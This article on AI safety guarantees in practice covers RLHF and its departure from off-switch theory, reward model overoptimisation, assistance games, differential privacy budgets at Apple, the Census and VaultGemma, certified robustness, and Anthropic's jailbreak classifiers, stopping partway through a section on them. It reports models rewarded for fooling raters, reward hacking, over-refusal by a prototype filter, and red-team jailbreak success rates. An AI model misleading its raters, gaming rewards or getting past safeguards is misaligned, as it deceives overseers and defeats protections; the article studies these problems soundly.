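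Later theorists have mostly extended the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and describes the patterns in the original paper as typically unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, assumed a human with limited reasoning and again found that the machine must be uncertain about the human's preferences to leave the switch alone. To use this result, a company would need a machine that tracks its uncertainty about what a person wants and chooses actions by their expected value to that person, which RLHF doesn't produce.

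### How RLHF works

The video clips that Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare lasted one or two seconds, and people could also call a tie or decline to choose. The reward model gave each clip a score r, and the *Bradley–Terry formula* turned the two scores into a prediction of the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess Elo ratings. The researchers adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted people's choices as well as possible. The off-switch paper uses the same curve for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, so RLHF did keep the theory's model of human error.

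Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors.

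2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a reward model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). For each pair, with yw the preferred answer and yl the rejected one, training reduced the loss −log σ(r(x, yw) − r(x, yl)). The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula written in terms of the difference between two scores.

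3. Reinforcement learning trained the language model on about 31,000 customer prompts. The model wrote one answer, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended.

In the third step, the basic version of the training maximised the average value of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / πSFT(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and πSFT(y|x) is the probability that the imitation-trained model from step 1 gives to it. The subtracted part is a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty is 2.3β, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. OpenAI included it to stop the model from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. The final InstructGPT models had one more term, which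 rewarded them for still predicting ordinary text well.

### What the simplification dropped

In the earlier theories, a robot considers a range of goals that a person might have. The reward model replaced that range with a single estimate. Christiano and colleagues had kept a rough measure of uncertainty by training several reward models and asking people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They used this measure only to choose questions, and on some tasks it made the results worse. With a single score, an answer that could be either excellent or terrible may look the same as one that is reliably mediocre. A language model trained on such scores may still ask questions or wait for permission, but only if the raters happened to prefer answers that did so. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it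 rewards single answers that people rate highly.

The CIRL proof about averages offers a partial defence, since a robot that will learn nothing more can safely act on its average estimate. But a deployed assistant still has a lot to learn about each user. The reward model's score is also a best fit to a limited set of comparisons, not the average in the proof, and it can be badly wrong about unfamiliar answers.

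OpenAI also relied largely on a fixed dataset instead of continuing interaction. Christiano and colleagues had collected comparisons throughout training. When they tested collecting them only at the beginning, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless volleys. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could repeat the second and third steps with fresh comparisons, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had gone through only the imitation step. The raters could rank answers, but they couldn't teach by choosing an action for what it would reveal, as the human in CIRL did when she made one paperclip and one staple.

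In CIRL, the person who knows the goal also teaches the robot. OpenAI's contractors judged answers to prompts that other people had often written, and had to guess what those people wanted. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI usually had only one of them label each comparison. OpenAI's researchers also influenced the results by instructing contractors in writing to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed all this, and wrote that they had aligned the model to a specific group of people and not to a broader notion of human values.

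Finally, RLHF made human approval the goal itself rather than evidence about the goal. The robot in CIRL uses human behaviour as evidence of what a person values, and gains nothing by misleading that person. A model in RLHF is rewarded for predicted approval, so it is rewarded for an answer that fools the raters. Of all the changes, this one comes closest to distortion, because it can train a model to mislead people, which the original theory was meant to prevent.

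### Training too hard against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer pushes a model too far towards high scores. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

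They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these curves:

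Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy starts to mislead. (This β is unrelated to the one in the training objective.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see improvement throughout. The evidence for the shape of the best-of-n curve is good, because the researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

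Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its performance peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The researchers tried only two sizes of language model, so this pattern may not hold for others.

The result for the KL penalty matters most for products. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits the damage, but developers still have to find the right stopping point, and they can't find it from the proxy score.

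Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh feedback. If a developer covers the same total distance in k rounds, with new comparisons and a new reward model each time, their formula predicts that the final score rises by βd log k. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it, but it suggests that relying on a fixed dataset lowers the final score.

Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out rater error, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Real raters can choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Over-optimisation against real people's ratings could therefore be worse than these curves suggest.

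Later research found the same problem in newer methods. Some developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

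Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely go with a given amount of data. They proved that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is how much the answers vary in quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly the logarithm of pM, a developer who moves the model further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Extra data also helps slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter.

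They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable reward, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained only 57%. The experiments are strong evidence of sharply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula, since √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well. The experiments also used no human labels.

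The proof assumes that researchers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. A robot in CIRL would choose its questions based on what it had already learned, so the limit might not apply to it. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Researchers have also tried to bring some uncertainty back into RLHF, for example by training several reward models and scoring an answer cautiously when the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues report that such methods can reduce over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), which they cite, concludes that using several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

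### The case for the simpler method

The best defence of RLHF is that it worked on large models and cost little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3. Raters preferred that model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

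The training made the models worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an *alignment tax*, the loss of other abilities that an alignment method causes, and they removed most of it by mixing ordinary text into the training. They argued that companies might not adopt a method with a high tax and would instead use more capable but unaligned models.

Part of this evidence is circular, because a model trained to produce answers that raters prefer should do well when similar raters judge it. The results on invented information are more convincing because they concern a specific fault. The safety gains were uneven. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no better without that instruction and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be toxic.

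CIRL was not a practical alternative in 2022, because nobody had shown how to apply it to a large language model. OpenAI's alternatives were to give GPT-3 better prompts or to stop after the imitation step, and raters liked the results of both less than those of preference training. Christiano and colleagues drew mainly on separate research into learning from ratings and rankings and discussed CIRL in one short paragraph, so preference training was not a finished theory that a product team had stripped down. Users didn't lose a guarantee, since the off-switch proof had never covered language models.

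RLHF solved the immediate problem, and researchers largely set aside, rather than weakened, the part of the theory that dealt with uncertainty and deference. Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games, the wider family that includes CIRL, remained poorly studied because the obstacles seemed insurmountable for complex tasks. That explains why companies chose RLHF, but it is not a reason to be content with what RLHF leaves out.

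### Attempts to restore what was lost

*AssistanceZero* is the most direct attempt to scale up the original idea. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game in which an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. Only the person knows the design. There are more than 10^400 possible designs, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

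Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this. The researchers first tried PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then developed a method that separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the likely rewards, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan.

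They tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that hadn't appeared in training:

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a separate study with real people, participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from correction. When it built the walls too high and the participant broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

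This restores most of what RLHF dropped. The assistant stays uncertain about the goal, learns during the task and works for its current user. Its reward comes from the finished house, so it gains nothing by only appearing helpful. But this is much easier in Minecraft than it would be for a chatbot. The researchers had a collection of complete house designs to train on and could count how many blocks were wrong. Nobody has a comparable collection of what people want from a conversation, or an exact score for whether they got it. The method also depends on a good model of human behaviour, and an assistant trained with a poor one could misread real users. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using assistance games in place of RLHF for language models, but their Minecraft results don't show that this would work.

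*The Oversight Game* (2025) models deference as a choice the AI system makes at each step between acting alone and asking a human. The off-switch game is a special case with only one step. The system asks because of rewards it has learned rather than built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. This may suit current training methods better, but it makes deference depend on getting those rewards right.

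Companies have restored parts of the original idea in simpler ways. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings brought real users back into training, but only as another source of approval to maximise. Runtime approval in production agents resembles the robot's option of proposing an action and waiting, except that the surrounding software enforces the pause, whatever the model's goals are. This check still depends on the person's judgement. If she approves every request without reading it, the action worth either +10 or −10 has an expected value of 2, the same as if the robot had acted without asking her.

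## Privacy guarantees and the parameters chosen in practice

Unlike the off-switch proof, the theorem behind *differential privacy* applies to live systems. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a way to use a collection of personal data while limiting what anyone can learn about a single person in it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since deployed it. Differential privacy doesn't align a model's goals, but it is the clearest case of a formal guarantee that weakened in production, because each organisation chooses the number that sets how strong its own guarantee is.

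### What epsilon limits

Researchers call that number ε (epsilon), or the *privacy budget*. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and A is a method that uses some randomness to compute a result from a dataset. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the standard definition. A is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

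P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Under differential privacy, one person's data can make a result at most exp(ε) times as likely, where ε (epsilon) is a chosen parameter. A second parameter, δ (delta), allows for rare exceptions in which the ratio is larger. Deployed systems often set δ between one in ten billion and one in a hundred thousand.

The protection comes from randomness. Suppose a phone reports whether its owner uses a certain emoji, and gives the true answer 73% of the time and a false one 27% of the time. A "yes" is then about 2.7 times as likely from someone who uses the emoji as from someone who doesn't. Since exp(1) is about 2.7, ε is about 1. The company can't tell whether any one "yes" is true, but it can still estimate the total. If 30% of a million people use the emoji, about 41% of the answers will be "yes", and the company can estimate the 30% from that figure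 and the known rate of false answers.

The limit holds against every observer, even one who already knows everybody else's data. Suppose an observer suspects that a particular person's record is in the dataset. Seeing the result can multiply the odds by at most exp(ε), again leaving δ aside:

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
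| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 16 | over 99.9999% | over 99.999% |

### Repeated releases and the unit of protection

Organisations usually use a person's data more than once. Under the *composition* theorems, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the separate losses, so four releases with an ε of 1 have a combined ε of up to 4. That could raise an observer's certainty from 50% to 98%, compared with 73% after a single release. In the emoji example, if the phone answers the same question every day for a month, with fresh randomness each time, about 22 of its 30 answers will be true, and the company can take the majority answer as the true one. More careful calculations often give a smaller total than addition, but the total still grows with each release.

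An ε also means little without its *unit of protection*, the piece of data that the guarantee hides. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines gives the example of an invented dataset of hospital visits in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets*. The same model has an ε of 2 for a single diagnosis, 7 for a visit and 21 for everything the hospitals hold on a person. All three figures are correct, but a hospital that published only the first would mislead its patients. Real systems have similar gaps. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, also by Desfontaines, includes a LinkedIn tool for marketers with an ε of 0.15 for each query. Each analyst can send many queries, up to a total ε of 34.9 per month.

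### Apple's daily budget

In 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect some data from iPhones and Macs. The device adds randomness before sending the data, so even Apple doesn't see the true values. Apple did not say what ε it had chosen. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) by decompiling the Mac software, tracing it as it ran and changing its settings files to see what happened.

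Each report had an ε of 1 or 2, which is typical of academic papers. But the settings allowed several reports a day:

| Type of data | Loss per report | Reports per day | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The app-link feature did not yet seem to work on Macs, so the actual maximum privacy loss there was 6 a day, compared with 14 on iPhones. Apple renewed the budget every day and let unused amounts carry over, and the researchers found no lifetime limit. At 6 a day, the permitted loss reaches 180 after 30 days, and by then the theorem puts no meaningful limit on what Apple could learn.

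Apple could also change the guarantee without telling anyone. It doubled the number of new words a Mac could report each day between two minor versions of macOS. Tang and colleagues found that the permitted daily privacy loss had risen by at least 29 in a test version of the next iPhone software.

Apple later published its privacy parameters for each report. Desfontaines converts these into daily privacy losses of 16 for new words, 8 for search hints and 4 for emoji. The daily loss for new words alone equals the total that Tang and colleagues criticised for all four types of data.

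Adding up the privacy losses assumes that somebody could link all the reports from one device. Apple says it sends no user or device identifiers with the reports, which should make linking them much harder. Tang and colleagues left the effect of this for future work. Leaving out identifiers may well protect users, but they have to trust Apple to handle the reports as it says, and adding randomness on the device was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

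### Accuracy and privacy in the 2020 US Census

Federal law requires the US Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. In earlier censuses, the bureau relied mainly on swapping some details between records before publishing its tables. It later tested this protection on the 2010 results. According to the National Academies' *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* (2020), the bureau inferred the location, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 308,745,538 reconstructed records, the full 2010 count. The bureau concluded that swapping no longer worked and adopted differential privacy for 2020.

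It started with a fairly strict setting and loosened it twice:

| Version of the redistricting data | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε | Largest possible change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four test releases, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 times |
| Test release, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 200,000 times |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 330 million times |

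The last column is exp(ε). In the worst case, the final setting would raise an observer's chance of guessing correctly from one in 330 million, about the chance of picking a given US resident at random, to one in two.

The bureau made both increases because analysts had found serious distortions in the early test data for small areas and for race and ethnicity. It therefore required that, in places with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group be within five percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time (California Department of Finance, *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*). When it announced the final setting, the Census Bureau (2021) said that most of the last increase went to population totals and to race and ethnicity statistics. It refused requests for nearly perfect figures for individual blocks because those would have made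 the protection unworkable.

The bureau clearly weakened the guarantee, but it did so openly. It published each ε, explained the changes and promised to release the code. Even so, the best-known figure, an ε of 19.61, covers only the redistricting data. The bureau tracked privacy loss with a related measure, ρ, which also adds up across releases. The redistricting data used a ρ of 2.63, and the five other 2020 Census releases in Desfontaines's list used a combined 52.7, so the redistricting data account for about a twentieth of the total.

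The bureau also excluded some statistics from its privacy accounting as a matter of policy. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) calls these *invariants*. They include the state populations that determine seats in Congress, to which the bureau added no noise.

The bureau's openness about the new method made it easier to object to the errors. Earlier censuses had also contained errors from swapping, but the bureau kept the details secret, so few people could object. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines argues that differential privacy preserved more useful detail than any other method that stopped the reconstruction attack. But differential privacy was less accurate than the 2010 method, and users could now see the errors. Alabama sued to block the method, but the case was eventually dropped, and states used the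 new data to draw their voting districts.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned the method. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), forbids adding random noise to any of the bureau's statistical products. The bureau must now publish less detailed figures or, as a last resort, withhold them. The order gave no reason, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), but officials later said that noise erodes trust because the techniques are hard to explain. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban covers only new products, so the published 2020 results stand.

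The permitted methods also have drawbacks. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that bureau officials admitted in August that they would have to stop publishing some data. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who had advised the bureau, told the outlet that others can often reverse both methods, which was one reason for developing differential privacy. A formal result can thus be deployed and then dropped without anyone finding a fault in the proof.

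### VaultGemma and the cost for language models

Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word, including personal details. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained with differential privacy from the start. Many developers apply the method only to *fine-tuning*, the later training on a smaller dataset, which leaves the much larger pre-training data unprotected. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private can give a false sense of security.

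In ordinary training, each example contributes to the change in the model's parameters. Google limited the size of each example's contribution, added up the contributions from a batch of about 518,000 examples and added random noise to the total. The batches were this large so that the noise would be small compared with what the examples had in common. Google repeated this step 100,000 times on 2,048 chips.

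Google's guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. This ε is much smaller than Apple's or the Census Bureau's, but the guarantee covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 750 words of English. A longer document is split across several sequences. Some documents also appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. If the ε for each copy is added up, the total for a short document that appeared seven times could be as high as 14. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages gets no useful guarantee. Google probably couldn't have offered a guarantee for each person, because web text rarely shows which pages concern the same person.

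Google tested the model's privacy in practice by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training data and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no memorised text, even when allowing for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model it tested had memorised some.

The cost was a large drop in ability:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
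|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The table may overstate how much privacy reduces usefulness, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and training methods, while Gemma 3 used newer ones. A fairer test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the noise and one without.

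VaultGemma is also less reliable about facts than Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored models by the share of their claims that were factually supported. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. A company that used differential privacy to protect people in the training data would therefore give its users more false answers, which conflicts with another safety goal.

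Google released VaultGemma mainly to encourage research. The differentially private language models used in products do narrower tasks. Google's Gboard keyboard predicts the next word with models whose ε ranges from 0.69 to 10.61 depending on the language. Google also says that it used differential privacy to create artificial training data for a safety classifier, which controls the output of a language model on mobile devices, but it hasn't reported the parameters. Desfontaines's list has no entry for OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggests that the main chat assistants offer no public guarantee of this kind. He expects that the list is incomplete, though, so either company could still be using the method.

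### Comparing published guarantees

These systems protect such different things that nobody can rank them by ε alone:

| System | ε | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 2 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Microsoft's policy for machine learning | 4 | One user's data over six months |
| Apple, new words | 16 | One user's data for one day |
| 2020 Census, redistricting data | 19.61 | One person |

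Microsoft's guarantee is probably the strictest of the four, although VaultGemma has the smaller epsilon. A user who types new words on an Apple device for six months could reach a total epsilon of nearly 3,000.

Even when the unit of protection is the same, ε can mislead. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, Kulynych points out that a system with an ε of 6 can be less private than one with an ε of 8 if their δ values differ. Kulynych proposes that developers of machine-learning systems report a single number, μ, instead. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) finds that μ closely matches the full privacy behaviour of several important systems, including the Census. Reporting μ would make comparisons easier, but readers would still need to know the unit of protection.

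*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, arranges the checks on such claims in a pyramid. ε and the unit of protection are at the top. An evaluator then has to check what those depend on, including whether the algorithm and its code are correct, who can access the original data and how the organisation collected it. A company could publish a low ε and still expose everyone's data if its database is badly secured.

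Buyers can use the guidelines to question a vendor who claims that nobody could ever be identified. Few other safety properties have anything comparable. Deciding how much privacy is enough is still difficult. OpenDP, a project that builds open-source privacy tools, says there are few recommendations for choosing the threshold and that the right choice often depends on the context. Google researchers Vassilvitskii, Chien and Thakurta name both the lack of practical guidance and the loss of performance as obstacles to adoption.

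### Two readings of a large epsilon

One reading of these figures is that a large ε guarantees almost nothing. At an ε of 7, a 10% suspicion can become 99% certainty, and the limits for Apple and the Census are far looser. An organisation with such a setting can still truthfully say that it uses differential privacy, and most users can't tell its guarantee from a strong one, especially if it doesn't publish its parameters.

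The worst case may overstate the practical risk. The theorem allows for an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows everything except the one fact they want and targets the most exposed person in the dataset. Real attackers know much less. The calculated ε is also an upper limit, and better mathematics sometimes lowers it without changing the system. Several figures in Desfontaines's list fell when he switched to a tighter formula. He writes that systems with a large ε have held up surprisingly well against practical attacks, although the data is limited and researchers don't fully understand why.

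Desfontaines also argues that without differential privacy, an organisation would usually publish the data anyway, using an improvised method with no guarantee, and researchers have often broken such methods. John Abowd, who led the Census Bureau's switch to differential privacy, describes it as a move from infinite privacy loss to bounded loss, which the bureau could then work to reduce. Desfontaines is paid to help organisations use differential privacy, so he has an interest in this argument, but the 2010 reconstruction supports it.

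The second reading is a good argument for using the method, but it changes the reason for trusting it. If a system with an ε of 16 is safe because known attacks fail, its safety is an empirical result that a better attack could overturn. Differential privacy was attractive because it also covered attacks that nobody had thought of yet. The theorem is still useful at that setting because, if a new attack works, the organisation can lower ε until the guarantee becomes meaningful again, whereas an improvised method might need a complete redesign. The Census Bureau can't make that adjustment for its 2030 results while the ban on noise remains in force.

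## What a safeguard costs to run

VaultGemma scored low on tests because of its privacy guarantee. Ouyang and colleagues used the term alignment tax for lost abilities like these, but in a broader sense it covers every burden a safety method adds. A safeguard can use computing power on every request. It can delay replies or lead the company to postpone a release. It can make the model refuse people who meant no harm and perform worse at permitted work. Staff also have to retest and retrain it as models, users and attackers change. A competitor that skips the safeguard avoids all of these burdens.

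The methods that reached products quickly mostly cost money once, during training, and add little or nothing to the cost of each answer. A filter that checks every request, or a proof that a company has to redo for each new input, costs money for as long as the product runs.

### A certificate for each image

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, and later attacks broke many of them. *Randomised smoothing* is a defence with a provable guarantee. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, has the classifier label them and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, so the alteration can shift the vote only slightly. If the winning label is far enough ahead, no small alteration can change the result.

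Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far ahead it must be. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability pA, and it gets the runner-up with probability pB. The label then stays the same for every change smaller than the certified radius

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

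The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

For example, if σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog" and the other 10% "wolf", the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, an attacker could change one pixel by 163 steps, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each, and the label would still be "dog".

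Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by running the network repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate pA, the probability of that label, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds for each photograph in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Labelling a photograph without a certificate needed only 100 runs and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then gave no answer 12% of the time.

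Faster chips shorten each run, but the number of runs follows from the statistics. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, 100 runs can prove a radius of only about 1.5σ, and 100,000 runs raise that to about 3.8σ. More noise also allows a larger radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise:

| Certified radius | Images labelled correctly with a certificate | Images labelled correctly, with or without one |
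|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### Why the proof fits language models poorly

The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it could cover networks too large for earlier proofs. It is harder to apply to text because words have no clear equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep it. A developer could add noise to the numbers that represent words inside a model, but the resulting radius wouldn't match any recognisable set of sentences a user might type.

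The theorem also assumes that an attacker can make only small changes to an original input, but someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can write any prompt. The vote also needs a fixed list of labels, and 100,000 noisy runs of a chatbot could give 100,000 different replies. A safety filter avoids this problem because it only has to choose between allowing and blocking, but it would still have to run 100,000 times. If each run cost a hundredth of a cent, a certificate would cost about $10 per request.

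Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) stated that, to the company's knowledge, no fully robust deep-learning model was in production. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) stated that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past its safeguards. Companies therefore rely on testing. The evidence for the safeguards that Anthropic and Google have put into products comes from tests in which people and programs tried to get past them and the developers counted how often they succeeded.

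### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's safeguard against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons began as two language models that monitor a third. One checks the user's prompt and the other checks the reply. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a *constitution*, a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The model that checks replies updates a harm score with every token, so the chatbot can show a reply as it writes it and stop if the score gets too high. A filter that needed the complete reply would make every user wait for it.

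Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the prototype in a paper also called *Constitutional Classifiers*. They built it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model it guarded. An estimated 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying, without success, to find a *universal jailbreak*, one strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

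The researchers then built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. They added many more kinds of harmless content to the constitution, varied the training examples more and reset the scores at which the classifiers block a request. The new version, which had rules only about chemical weapons, increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. The effect was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

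The prototype and the later version, which was more practical to run, were tested differently, so the prototype's test results and the later version's running costs describe different systems. The prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, underwent 3,000 hours of testing. The later version faced automated attacks, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when Claude had no classifiers. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to break a guarded version of Claude for a week, and one entry from the 339 participants contained a universal jailbreak.

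### How engineering cut the cost

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor and the steps that led to it:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious failures found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
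| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first step was to have a single classifier read each reply together with its prompt, which exposed harmful content that looked innocent on its own. This made the system cost 50% more to run because a larger model now had to read the replies.

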